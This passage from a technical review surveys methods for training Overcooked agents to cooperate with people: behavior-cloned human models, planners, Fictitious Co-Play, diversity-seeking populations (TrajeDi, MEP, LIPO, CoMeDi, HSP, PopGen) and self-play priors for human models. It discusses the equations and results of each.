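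A reviewer objected that the clone was an inappropriate baseline, because the aim is to work with a person rather than act like one. The comparison still supports the narrower conclusion that learning to respond to a model of a person had some advantage over copying people, since the clone-trained agent outperformed the clone.

The usual order did not hold for one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, where an agent and the proxy together outscored two self-play agents. Carroll and colleagues take this to mean that reinforcement learning had trouble learning the proxy's job. A self-play score is therefore not always close to the best that two players can achieve.

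The agents' behavior may help explain the ranking. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents learned to use only the upper of the two pots, while people use both. A self-play agent would therefore wait for its partner to deliver the soup from the upper pot while the partner was filling the lower one. The clone-trained agent used whichever pot suited the situation. In Coordination Ring, it kept to the shorter path when carrying a dish to a finished soup, even with someone in the way, but usually followed its partner's direction when bringing onions. Carroll and colleagues saw similar behavior with the proxy and with live players, but describe these explanations as speculation.

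All these scores depend on how closely the proxy resembles people. The proxy has the same 64 inputs, network design and unstuck rule as the clone, and it learned from the other half of the same collection of games. Carroll and colleagues say the clone is probably closer to the proxy than to a real person, so the simulated gain is likely to be larger than the gain with people. It was larger than the gain in their own trial with live players, but the two results come from slightly different agents, because the researchers improved the training settings after that trial and reran only the simulations.

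### Where the clones were weak

In Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, most clones paired with a copy of themselves scored about as much as an average person. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, they scored much less. Carroll and colleagues call the clones in those two kitchens very poor human models but didn't test why they scored so low.

Forced Coordination had the fewest games, and the clone was trained on half of them, six of twelve. The two cooks in this layout do different jobs, so those games gave the clone only six examples of each job. In Cramped Room, both players work in the same space with the same equipment, so the clone's eight games gave it sixteen examples of people sharing the same work.

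Weak play also lowers the score more in Forced Coordination. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* points out that the weaker of the two players limits the score there. A competent cook in Cramped Room can make up for a partner who has stopped, but nobody in Forced Coordination can. When a clone plays with its copy in Forced Coordination, either one can halt all progress.

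Players may also have more distinct styles in these two kitchens. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) found separate clusters of partner play styles in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, and more uniform behavior in the other three. If people differ in the same way, a clone fitted to all of them might switch from one person's style to another's partway through a task. In Counter Circuit, for example, it might put an onion on the table for its partner, then pick it up again to carry it round.

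*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* gives more direct evidence on how people divide the work. It calculates two ratios for each player: their share of the pair's deliveries and their share of the onions put into pots. Someone who delivers eight of the pair's ten soups but supplies only six of the thirty onions has ratios of 0.8 and 0.2. The clones' ratios did not cover the full range of human ratios in Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The problem therefore extends beyond the kitchens where clones score badly. A clone can earn an average score and still give an agent no practice with a partner who only delivers or only fills pots.

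The simulated results in these two kitchens are harder to interpret because both the clones and the proxies were weak. An agent that does well with a weak proxy may have learned to compensate for an inept partner that doesn't resemble any person.

### Planners with the right and the wrong model

Carroll and colleagues repeated the comparison with planners, which search possible sequences of actions for the best one instead of learning from practice. The search algorithm, A*, explores the most promising partial plans first. A planner can calculate a plan from any state, so it should have no trouble with situations it has never encountered.

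One planner assumed an optimal partner. It computed the best joint plan for both cooks, took only its own first action, observed what the partner did and planned again. It looked three deliveries ahead and never planned to put an item on a counter. The other planner assumed the partner would act as a given human model predicted, and searched for the best actions to take with that partner.

Limited computing time restricted the experiment to two layouts, Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, and to games of 100 steps. The researchers multiplied the scores by four to make them comparable with those from 400-step games, so one soup more or less changes a reported score by 80 points. Van Veen later reran the experiment on the same two layouts in *Coupled and Model-based cooperative planning in Overcooked AI*.

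Two copies of the planner that assumed an optimal partner scored higher together than two self-play agents. Paired with the proxy, the same planner scored far below what was achievable. Much of the loss seemed to come from the planner expecting its partner to move without delay, when humans play much more slowly. A planner that used the proxy's exact policy as its partner model did well. But a planner that used the clone as its model often got stuck in a loop with the proxy for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing.

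The loops arose because the researchers made every player deterministic, since planning with a partner who acts at random takes too much computation. In each state, the clone and the proxy always took their most likely action. Suppose the proxy is standing in a narrow passage and its model assigns a 55 percent probability to standing still and 45 percent to stepping aside. The clone, trained on slightly different data, assigns 45 and 55 percent. The planner therefore predicts that its partner will step aside and tries to walk through, but the proxy stands still. Because the state hasn't changed, both players then repeat the same actions.

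If each player always takes the same action in a given state and the kitchen has no randomness, the current state determines the next one, s′ = f(s). Once the game returns to an earlier state, it therefore repeats the same sequence forever. By contrast, a proxy that drew its actions at random would step aside after about two steps on average, and the chance that it would still be there after 20 steps is less than one in 100,000.

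Choosing the most likely action also distorts the human model. People pause more than half the time, so "do nothing" is probably the most likely action in many states. A person who pauses in such a state 55 percent of the time soon moves on, but the deterministic model stays there unless something else changes. A planner with the exact model accounts for this and chooses a different plan, while a planner with a slightly wrong model doesn't, and it makes no allowance for errors in the model.

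In the previous section, u was the most that one move by the partner can change the remaining score. Between two deterministic players, u can be as large as all the points left in the game, so a tiny error in the model can lose all of them. The clone-trained agent used a model with the same errors, but it had practised with a clone whose moves varied from game to game, and it still did well with the proxy. The planner's failure is therefore evidence against treating a human model as certain, but much weaker evidence against using clones as training partners. The success with the exact model is a best case, since nobody has an exact model of a person.

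Carroll and colleagues also took the planners' results as evidence that a clone does more than expose the agent to a wider range of states, because a planner that can handle any state still did badly when it expected an optimal partner. State variety looks more important now, because Gessler and colleagues nearly closed the gap between self-play and cross-play scores in these kitchens by training agents on a wider variety of states.

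### Was the idea new?

The paper's harshest reviewer at NeurIPS 2019 wrote that the main idea was not new, because research in human-robot interaction had long shown that robots work better when they model real people than when they assume people act perfectly. The reviewer listed earlier work on planning with predicted human actions and on learning models of people from demonstrations, and called the behavior-cloned model basic. Another reviewer wrote that the gain was unsurprising in theory, because training with the wrong kind of partner amounts to training with the wrong rules of the game. That reviewer wanted to know in advance which tasks would benefit from a human model, since human data is often hard to get.

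Carroll and colleagues concede in the published paper that human-robot interaction researchers had already accepted their main point. They claim only that, to their knowledge, nobody had examined the assumption of an optimal partner in deep reinforcement learning, or tested whether population-based training fixes it. The critical reviewer accepted this distinction after reading their response, and according to the meta-review, all the reviewers rated the contribution highly. The distinction is fair because earlier robots mostly planned with a human model, and it wasn't obvious that the same lesson applied to programs trained by self-play, which had just beaten experts at several games.

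The reviewers' question about which human model to use was harder to settle. The usual model in earlier work is noisily optimal: people mostly choose good actions and sometimes choose worse ones. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) describes the most common version, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a sequence of actions τ grows exponentially with the return R(τ) it earns:

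P(τ) ∝ exp( β·R(τ) )

The number β sets how close to optimal the person is. At β = 0 every sequence is equally likely, and as β grows, the person becomes more likely to choose the best one. If β is 0.5 and the person chooses between a route that earns 20 points and one that earns 18, they take the better route 73 percent of the time.

This model needs almost no human data and makes a prediction in every state, including those that no recorded player reached. Its weakness is that it accounts only for points, so it gives both directions around Coordination Ring equal probability whatever β is. A clone can learn people's habits from the recordings.

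*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues, 2019) compared two kinds of human model in a simulated driving task: a "theory of mind" model built on assumptions about how people make decisions, and a black-box model that learned from data alone. When its assumptions were perfectly correct, the theory of mind model needed less data and might even work with data that didn't come from interaction with the current robot. The black-box model could fail to improve even with a lot of data, unless the data came from the right situations.

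Carroll and colleagues' clones are black-box models that learned only from games between two people, not from games with the agent that later trained with them. The black-box driving models had trouble when trained on this kind of data. Testing with a proxy can't reveal the problem, because the proxy learned from the same kind of games.

In their response to the reviewers, Carroll and colleagues added an experiment that compared their method with a noisily optimal human model, and the critical reviewer welcomed it. The published comparison doesn't include an agent trained with such a model. That agent would also be at a disadvantage when tested with the human proxy, because the proxy is a behavior clone and only the clone-trained agent has trained with a partner of the same design.

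## Simulated tests of agents trained with varied artificial partners

Cloning a human model requires recorded human games from every kitchen, and even with these, Carroll and colleagues' clones were poor stand-ins for people in two of the five kitchens. Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent without any human games and used the human proxy only as a test partner. For comparison, they also trained an agent with a cloned human partner.

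### Fictitious Co-Play

Their method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), takes its name from fictitious self-play, in which an agent for a competitive game practises against its own past versions. The procedure is short:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play. They differ only in their random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights. Each trains for a billion steps, and the program saves a copy, called a checkpoint, every ten million steps.
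2. Keep three checkpoints of each agent: the untrained one, the fully trained one, and the one whose score comes closest to half the final score.
3. Freeze these 96 policies. Train a new agent that plays each game with a partner drawn at random from the pool, and update only the new agent.

Different seeds can produce different conventions because self-play settles arbitrary choices by chance. If a run in Coordination Ring is equally likely to end up clockwise or anticlockwise, the chance that all runs go the same way is one in eight for four runs and about one in two billion for 32.

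The checkpoints give the agent partners of different skill levels. A half-trained cook may fill the pot but leave the finished soup standing, so an agent that practises with it learns to serve the soup itself. An untrained cook moves more or less at random, so the agent has to make the soup alone while keeping out of its partner's way. These weaker partners require no extra training, since every self-play agent passes through both stages.

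The new agent's network has a memory, so its next move can depend on what its partner did earlier in the game.

Strouse and colleagues compared the FCP agent with a self-play agent, a clone-trained agent and an agent from population play, in which 32 agents learn together by playing one another. The test partners were the human proxy, 60 new self-play agents of varying skill and network design, and five untrained agents. The FCP agent delivered the most soups with every kind of partner in every kitchen. With the human proxy, it beat even the clone-trained agent, which had practised with a model of the same design.

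However, the clones in this comparison learned from little data. The researchers recorded five games of 1,200 steps per kitchen and split them in half, so each clone learned from about 6,000 decisions per kitchen, a third of what Carroll and colleagues had. The clones again played badly in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. An agent that has practised with 32 untrained cooks is well prepared for a weak proxy, which may explain part of its lead.

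### What the pool needs

Strouse and colleagues then changed the pool. In one version they kept only the fully trained partners. In another they also varied the partners' network design, using networks with and without memory and with narrow or wide layers. The table gives the average number of soups in a 540-step game:

| Test partner | Full FCP pool | Trained partners only | Full pool, varied networks | Trained partners only, varied networks |
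|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| New self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Without the weaker checkpoints in its training pool, the agent delivered fewer than half as many soups when paired with the proxy. Varying the networks recovered some of the loss but didn't help when the pool already had the checkpoints.

The number of seeds mattered less. With the proxy, the agent delivered 8.4 soups after training with 4 seeds, 9.1 with 8, 10.2 with 16, 10.6 with 32, 10.4 with 64 and 10.8 with 128. Scores varied between training runs by about 0.3 to 0.6, so the differences beyond 16 seeds could be noise.

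Across the two experiments, the agent trained with only 12 partners (three checkpoints from each of four seeds) delivered 8.4 soups. The agent trained with 32 fully trained partners delivered 4.7. A range of skill among partners therefore helped more than a large number of conventions, at least with this proxy. The ablation does not show whether early checkpoints help because people also play imperfectly or because clumsy partners lead the agent into situations it would otherwise never encounter.

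Relying on random seeds to produce different conventions can miss some of them in harder games. Suppose only one self-play run in a hundred learns a particular convention. A pool of 32 seeds then has a 28 percent chance of including it, and a pool of 128 has a 72 percent chance. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that complex games may need an unrealistically large pool, and that a person has to select the partners by hand. They suggest training the partners to differ from one another, and several research groups have tried this.

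### Rewarding partners for acting differently

Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, train a population whose games unfold in different ways. Their method is called TrajeDi. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one game. Let pᵢ give the probability of each trajectory when agent i plays with its own copy, and let p̄ be the average of these distributions over the n agents. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

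JSD(π₁, …, πₙ) = H(p̄) − (1/n) Σᵢ H(pᵢ), where H(p) = −Σ p log p

H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable a distribution is. If all agents play alike, p̄ equals each pᵢ and the divergence is zero. The divergence reaches its maximum, log n, when no trajectory could have come from more than one agent.

*Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) writes out the whole objective. With π_B as the agent that will eventually play with strangers, training maximizes

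J(π_B, π_B) + α·JSD_γ(π₁, …, πₙ) + Σᵢ [ J(π_B, πᵢ) + J(πᵢ, πᵢ) ]

The terms in the sum reward π_B for playing well with every member and each member for playing well with a copy of itself. The weight α sets how much diversity counts. The subscript γ is a discount on actions, which lets researchers tune how sensitive the divergence is.

Lupu and colleagues tested TrajeDi in Hanabi on top of Other-Play, which randomly relabels a game's symmetries. Individual Other-Play agents averaged 23.65 points out of 25 in cross-play. A best response to a pool of such agents scored 23.66, so training with a pool alone made almost no difference. Adding TrajeDi's diversity term raised cross-play to 24.09, close to the 24.22 that these agents scored when paired with copies of themselves. The gain of about 0.4 points is several times the reported error, which was at most 0.07.

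*Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* objects that the training signal in TrajeDi can become extremely noisy, and looks at single actions instead of whole trajectories. Its method, MEP, averages the action probabilities of all n agents in a state into one mean policy π̄ and rewards a high entropy of that mean. Each agent plays with its own copy and receives

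R(s, a) − α log π̄(a | s)

The second part is a bonus for moves that are rare in the population. If the mean policy goes clockwise with probability 0.9 and anticlockwise with probability 0.1, and α is 0.04, going clockwise earns a bonus of 0.004 and going anticlockwise earns 0.092. An agent that can deliver as much soup going anticlockwise therefore gets more reward by doing so.

The entropy of the mean policy takes little compute and can't grow without limit, unlike a sum of pairwise differences between agents. But in any state, it equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the agents' action distributions plus the average entropy of the individual agents. It is therefore 0.69 both for two cooks who always walk in opposite directions and for two identical cooks who choose between those directions by coin toss at every step.

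The study's figures suggest that some of the gain in population entropy came from agents choosing actions at random. In Counter Circuit, the population entropy was 0.988 without the bonus and 1.791 at α = 0.04, which is almost the maximum for six actions. If each of the five agents had always made the same choice in a given state, the entropy could not have exceeded log 5, or 1.61, so some of them must have been choosing at random. In the study's video, one cook puts an onion down in a random spot. Random play is not necessarily a fault in a training partner, since FCP owes much of its success to partners that play badly.

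MEP also changes how often the final agent trains with each partner. Training on the plain average score lets the agent neglect difficult partners, because easy ones bring in most of the points. MEP therefore ranks the partners from easiest to hardest and draws them in proportion to rank^β. For example, if the agent currently scores 200, 120 and 40 with three partners, their ranks are 1, 2 and 3. With β = 1, it plays one sixth, one third and one half of its games with them, respectively. With β = 0, the draw is uniform, and with a very large β, the agent trains almost only with the hardest partner.

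When paired with human proxies, MEP scored higher than self-play, TrajeDi and FCP in all five kitchens, and removing either the entropy bonus or the ranking lowered its scores. MEP used a population of five, expanded with early checkpoints as in FCP. The FCP agents in the comparison used ten seeds instead of the 32 that Strouse and colleagues recommend, so the result supports the claim that MEP needs less compute more than the claim that it performs better.

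More weight on diversity is not always better. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) measured how often the agents in a Hanabi population chose the same action in the same situation. Without a diversity bonus, they soon did so almost every time. A bonus weight of 1 kept the agents fairly different. Raising the weight to 10 made them no more different and lowered their scores when they played with copies of themselves.

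### Different routes, same strategy

TrajeDi and MEP both compare what agents do, without regard to whether the difference matters to a partner. Consider a kitchen where one cook has to carry onions and the other has to serve, and three trained pairs of cooks:

- In pair A, cook 1 carries onions along the upper path and cook 2 serves.
- In pair B, cook 1 carries onions along the lower path and cook 2 serves.
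- In pair C, cook 1 serves and cook 2 carries onions.

Suppose each pair scores 200, the paths never get in anyone's way, and two cooks doing the same job deliver nothing. Mixing the pairs gives these scores:

| | Cook 2 from A | Cook 2 from B | Cook 2 from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook 1 from A | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Cook 1 from B | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Cook 1 from C | 0 | 0 | 200 |

If each pair always plays the same way, pairs A and B share no trajectory, so their divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. The divergence between pairs A and C is the same. Under the trajectory measure, adding B to a pool that contains A therefore counts as much as adding C.

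A new agent that plays cook 2 with partners from A and B can score 200 every time by serving, without ever touching an onion. If it then meets a person who wants to serve, the pair delivers nothing. With partners from A and C, serving every time averages only 100, so the agent has to watch which job its partner takes.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) makes the same point with two Overcooked conventions that divide the work identically and differ only in the route. It also introduces a small game, Blind Bandits, in which each player repeatedly goes left or right without seeing the other's moves. Many compatible joint strategies lead to one reward, S, but only one leads to another reward, G. Methods that reward differences in actions typically collect several versions of the S strategy and miss G, so an agent trained with the resulting population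 can't learn to play with a G partner.

Route B still has some value for training because a partner who takes the lower path shows the agent states that pair A never reaches. Gessler and colleagues mainly attributed poor cross-play to unfamiliar states. How much ignoring strategy hurts depends on whether new partners differ mainly in where they walk or in which job they do.

### Partners that cannot play with each other

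The score table above suggests that two strategies can also be counted as different if mixing them lowers the score. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, prove that incompatible policies can't be similar, and use this to build a population. In their method, LIPO, each agent learns to score high with a copy of itself and low with the other agents in the population. They report that LIPO found more solutions than earlier methods in several games with more than one goal. Agents trained with its populations were also more robust in a version of Overcooked with several recipes.

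Sarkar and colleagues use a similar objective but add one convention at a time. The value of a new convention πₙ is

J(πₙ, πₙ) − α·J(πₙ, π*)

where π* is the existing convention that works best with πₙ. With α = 1 and pair A already in the set, pair B is worth 200 − 200 = 0 and pair C is worth 200 − 0 = 200. The same subtraction works in Blind Bandits. Once the set contains an S strategy, every further S strategy is worth nothing, and training reliably finds G. According to *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025), adding conventions one by one while the earlier ones stay frozen is also more stable than LIPO's approach of training all agents at once.

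The weakness of this objective is that an agent can get a low cross-play score by sabotage. Suppose pair B begins each game with a signal in which cook 1 puts a plate in an odd place and cook 2 picks it up. If cook 2 leaves the plate there, cook 1 stops working. The signal might take enough time that the pair makes one fewer soup, so B scores 180 with itself. With a partner from pair A it now scores 0, which raises B's value from 0 to 180, although the two pairs still divide the work in the same way. Sarkar and colleagues call such a signal a handshake. An agent that trains with this pair mostly learns the signal, which no person will expect.

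*Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (2023) reported the same failure, in which training for low cross-play produced policies that detected whether they were playing with a copy of themselves. Its solution reinterprets what a player could have seen, so it requires hidden information, which Overcooked lacks.

Sarkar and colleagues' method, CoMeDi, instead makes the detection unreliable. Some training games begin with a stretch in which moves come from a random mix of self-play and play with another convention. At a random moment, without notice, the game continues as ordinary self-play, and only this part counts. A player who finds the plate untouched might therefore still be about to play with its own copy, and if it has stopped working it loses points. Training minimizes

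L(πₙ) = −J(πₙ, πₙ) + α·J(πₙ, π*) − β·J_M(πₙ, π*)

where J_M is the score in the counted part of these mixed games and β is its weight.

The researchers tested β in a game called Balance Beam. Two players stand on a line of five positions and move at the same time. They score if they land on the same position, and stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. The first convention, trained by self-play, worked well with a hand-written partner that prefers the right side (1.368) and badly with one that prefers the left (0.384). A useful second convention would work well with the left-leaning partner.

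| Weight β | Score with own copy | Cross-play score with first convention | Cross-play games with a step off the line | Score with left-leaning partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 1.128 |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 1.272 |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 1.384 |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 1.232 |

Without the mixed games, the new convention has the lowest cross-play score, which is the goal of objectives like LIPO's, but it is also the worst partner for the left-leaning agent. At β = 1 the correction is too strong, and in 24 percent of games the agent follows exactly the same path as the first convention. The best weight here was 0.5, while the Overcooked agents used 1, so the weight needs tuning for each game.

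Optimizing for incompatibility can also favor a population that omits partners an agent needs to train with. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) constructs a small game with four corner cells and compares two populations. One contains a policy for each corner, which an agent needs to prepare for every partner. The other contains two policies for corner A and two for corner B. LIPO's objective is 36 − 48α for the full set and 40 − 40α for the set with duplicates, so the incomplete set scores higher by 4 + 8α for every positive weight α.

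### Partners with preferences of their own

All the partners so far want soup, even if they go about it clumsily or sabotage strangers. People may care about other things, such as keeping to one task. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, the study that found human proxies too narrow, builds this into the game. In its method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), the agent πₐ and its partner π_w play together but maximize different rewards:

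πₐ maximizes J(πₐ, π_w | Rₜ), and π_w maximizes J(πₐ, π_w | R_w)

Rₜ is the ordinary reward for delivering soup and R_w is the partner's hidden reward. At a solution, neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. In Overcooked, the hidden reward is a weighted sum of events, such as picking up a dish or putting an onion in a pot, with randomly drawn weights. A partner with a large weight on onions and none on deliveries keeps filling pots and leaves serving to the other player. Repeating this with many random weights gives a population of partners with different specialties.

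The study proves that every human policy that is consistent and doesn't adapt to its partner is optimal for some hidden reward. For example, a reward that gives a point whenever the player does what a certain person would do makes imitating that person the best strategy. But writing down that reward requires already knowing how the person would act, and random weights on a short list of kitchen events can produce only a small part of what people might do. Sarkar and colleagues add that somebody has to choose the events, which may be impractical in a complicated game.

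HSP varies its partners' goals, whereas FCP's partners differ in how well they pursue one goal and CoMeDi's differ in how they divide the work to reach it. Even a highly skilled HSP partner may therefore forgo points, and the agent has to work around that.

### Does more diversity help?

All these methods are based on the assumption that training with a more diverse population produces a better agent. Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, a paper in the proceedings of the ToM4AI workshop.

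They used quality-diversity search (QD), which looks for many good solutions that differ in chosen ways. Their search sorted pairs of cooks by the number of onions picked up, dishes picked up and ingredients put in pots. Each count had ten levels, which makes a grid of 1,000 cells, and the search kept the highest-scoring pair for each cell. They then trained one agent with this population and one with each of four earlier kinds, and tested all five with unfamiliar artificial partners in six Overcooked kitchens:

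| Population | Spread in subtasks | Variance in skill | Effect of swapping partners | Score with new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 8.61 | 14.32 | 32.81 | 0.51 |
| MEP | 6.65 | 16.97 | 9.82 | 0.47 |
| TrajeDi | 7.24 | 16.24 | 6.59 | 0.46 |
| FCP | 7.46 | 16.36 | 11.84 | 0.38 |
| QD | 10.34 | 4.77 | −8.55 | 0.24 |

The QD population had the widest spread in the subtasks its cooks performed, but the agent trained with it scored lowest. Across the five populations, the rank correlation between spread and score was −0.4, on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). Without QD, the correlation was 0.2, which suggests that spread is a weak predictor of score even among the older methods.

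But QD also had by far the lowest variance in skill. The search kept only the best pair in each cell, while the other populations include early checkpoints. Strouse and colleagues had already found that an agent trained without early checkpoints in its pool makes fewer than half as many deliveries with the proxy. The lack of early checkpoints may also explain the QD agent's poor score. The experiment is strong evidence that variety in subtasks can't replace variety in skill, and weaker evidence that variety in subtasks is useless. QD's cooks also started from one trained network, and the search changed only its last layer, so they may resemble one another in ways that subtask counts don't capture.

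Hedayatian and colleagues propose a different predictor. They had the trained agent play a game with one partner from its population, then repeated the game with a different partner taking over halfway. If the agent has been adjusting to the first partner, the swap should hurt its performance. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.7 with the scores. With five populations, however, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that high about 12 percent of the time (14 of the 120 possible orderings). The swap did not hurt the QD agent's performance, and the researchers suspect that it followed the same routine with every partner. They suggest training agents directly to model their partners.

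Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, do something close to this. They argue that a varied population is not enough once teams grow beyond two, because simulated partners can't cover everything people do and a best response may settle into a robust but rigid routine. They first train teams with an MEP-style bonus, plus a reward for actions that make a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely. A second network then learns to recognize which of these teams the current game resembles. If it assigns probability p(m) to team m, and that team's normalized score is S(m), the current game has an estimated quality of

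Q = Σₘ p(m)·S(m)

The final agent earns an extra reward whenever Q rises over the next few steps. Suppose the game looks equally like a team with a score of 0.9 and a team with a score of 0.3, so Q is 0.6. If the agent's next moves make the game look certain to be the better team's, Q rises to 0.9 and the agent gains 0.3. In simulated games with two and three cooks, this agent outscored strong methods based on diversity alone. The reward could be a drawback with people because it encourages the agent to draw its partner into patterns the agent already knows, so a person with a different routine may have to adjust to the agent.

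### Partners described in words

*PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, October 2026) defines variety by what a partner is trying to do. A large language model first writes many short descriptions of possible partners, such as a cook who specializes in taking onions to the pot. It then selects the ones that are realistic, relevant to the game and specific, and turns each into a program that plays the game. A second model checks sample games to judge whether the program behaves as described, and a third suggests corrections until the program does so or the attempts run out.

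To measure diversity, the researchers convert each description into a vector of length 1, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. If eₖ is the embedding of description k, the distance between descriptions k and l is √(2(1 − eₖ·eₗ)), which is 0 for identical meanings and about 1.41 for unrelated ones. Diversity is the average distance over all pairs. Two descriptions of a cook who carries onions, one by the upper path and one by the lower, would be close together.

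The final agent trains with the frozen programs and, as in MEP, plays more often with the difficult ones. Teiletche and colleagues tested it in Overcooked and three other cooperative games, with scripted partners they had written in advance and never shown to the language models. It had the highest average score in all four games, but its lead over CoMeDi in Overcooked and one other game was within the variation between runs.

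They also checked which jobs each agent did in Overcooked, averaged over four scripted partners with different habits. The table gives the number of actions per game, with each action's share of all the subtasks the agent completed:

| Training population | Onions put in pots | Soups scooped |
|---|---|---|
| PopGen | 2.7 (26%) | 2.8 (27%) |
| Self-play agents from several seeds | 0.0 (0%) | 1.8 (56%) |
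| FCP | 0.0 (0%) | 1.2 (62%) |
| MEP | 0.2 (9%) | 1.1 (52%) |
| CoMeDi | 6.1 (68%) | 0.5 (6%) |

The FCP agent never put an onion in a pot. Teiletche and colleagues trace this to its training partners, which mostly fetched onions themselves, so the agent had no reason to learn to do it. This is the problem with pairs A and B on a larger scale. Training with different seeds produces variety in choices like clockwise or anticlockwise, where both options are equally easy to learn. But if one division of labor is easier to learn than the others, most seeds will arrive at it, and adding seeds will not help much.

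Because averages can hide such gaps, the researchers also reported each agent's score with its worst scripted partner. In Overcooked, this score was 0 for the self-play and FCP populations, 2.3 for MEP, 11.2 for CoMeDi and 31.2 for PopGen. Even PopGen's score is worth less than two soups, and it varied widely between runs (standard deviation 44.6).

Another experiment varied the number of distinct partners, using copies to keep the pool at eight. With one or two distinct partners, every agent failed completely with at least one scripted partner. With three or more, the worst score rose, to as much as 39 on average. Adding a fourth distinct partner raised the average score by 34 percent, and later ones added little. Measured diversity also leveled off at four, at about 0.51. Diversity and performance rose together here, unlike in Hedayatian and colleagues' comparison, perhaps because every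 program in the pool came from the same procedure and only the range of roles changed.

When the researchers used the same descriptions to write reinforcement learning rewards instead of writing programs from them, the resulting partners followed their descriptions in 43 percent of sample games, compared with 66 percent for the programmed partners. Agents trained with the reward-based partners also scored lower in all four games.

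The test still favors PopGen in one respect. Its training partners, like the test partners, are hand-written or machine-written programs with a clear role, while the other agents practised with neural networks. The clone-trained agent had a similar advantage when tested with the human proxy. People change roles during a game and do several jobs at once, so success with four scripted specialists is weak evidence that an agent will play well with people. Teiletche and colleagues did not test their agent with people and say a human study is still necessary.

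## Richer human models from small amounts of data

Recorded human games are scarce. Carroll and colleagues kept 12 to 17 games per kitchen, and Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) kept 28 to 31 for each of four kitchens they added in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*. Clones fitted to so few games have no data for many states, and each clone blends the habits of everybody who played.

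A clone without memory that chooses afresh at each of ten steps between two equally common methods will stick to one method throughout in only 1 of 512 attempts on average. *Behavior Transformers* (2022) compared clones trained on mixed demonstrations of pushing two blocks into two bins, and reported that most of them soon drifted into unfamiliar states or kept switching between the demonstrated methods. More recordings would fill in missing states, but a clone without memory would still mix methods however many people the researchers recorded.

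Knott and colleagues also trained agents with several clones instead of one. Researchers working on Hanabi and Diplomacy have used reinforcement learning that keeps an agent close to human play. Others have tried to build a better human model from the same small amount of gameplay data.

### Starting from competent play

Before training, a neural network has random weights and gives Overcooked's six actions similar probabilities. Cloning corrects this only where there is data. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, point out that a random start amounts to assuming that people act at random until the data show otherwise. They assume instead that people play closer to optimally than to chance. Their procedure has four steps:

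1. Train a self-play agent on randomly generated kitchens, seven squares by five, of which about ten trillion are possible.
2. Copy its weights into the network that will serve as the human model.
3. Continue training that network by behavior cloning on human games.
4. Train a best response to the finished human model, again on random kitchens.

The human games then only have to teach the network how people differ from a competent player, for example by pausing.

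Yang and colleagues tested this on a simulated person so they could compare each model with the player it imitates. The simulated person picks the next job, plans a route and follows it, but at every step it waits with probability 0.5, a figure based on human recordings. It played one game with a copy of itself in each of 40 kitchens, which gave about 32,000 recorded steps. The researchers then tested the models in five other kitchens, ranging from very easy to very hard.

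A plain clone of these games scored zero in all five. It completed the first parts of the job and then got stuck. Carroll and colleagues' clones could cook, but each learned only one kitchen and took 64 hand-designed numbers as input. Yang and colleagues gave their networks the full state of the game, because it would be very hard to design features that suit every possible kitchen. Initializing the clone with self-play weights brought its score much closer to the simulated person's.

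The cross-entropy loss did not reflect this improvement. In the test kitchens it averaged 1.60 for the plain clone, 1.70 for the clone that started from self-play, and 1.61 for a version of the self-play clone in which only the last layer was trained. A model that ignored the kitchen and always gave 50 percent to waiting and 10 percent to each other action would have a lower loss than all three, about 1.50. The plain clone had moved towards this behavior by giving waiting too much probability.

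Yang and colleagues then trained an agent with each human model and paired it with the simulated person. The agent trained with the plain clone did worse than a self-play agent, so training with a bad enough clone can be worse than using no human data. The agents trained with the improved clones scored highest in almost every kitchen, though sometimes by slim margins. They kept out of their partner's way, while the self-play agent often forced the partner to change course.

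The simulated person suits this method well, though, because in the main experiments it follows its planned route without error and differs from a competent player almost only in pausing. Yang and colleagues argue that real people in these kitchens also fall short mainly in speed, and preliminary tests with two other simulated people gave similar results. But self-play weights also encode the self-play agent's conventions, so in a state that the human games don't cover, the model may go clockwise only because that agent did.

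### GAMMA: generating partners with different styles

The improved clone is still a single player without memory, so it blends people's styles as before. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, address the blending. Their method, GAMMA, represents a player's style as a list z of 16 numbers, called a latent variable because nobody observes or labels it. The model is a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks:

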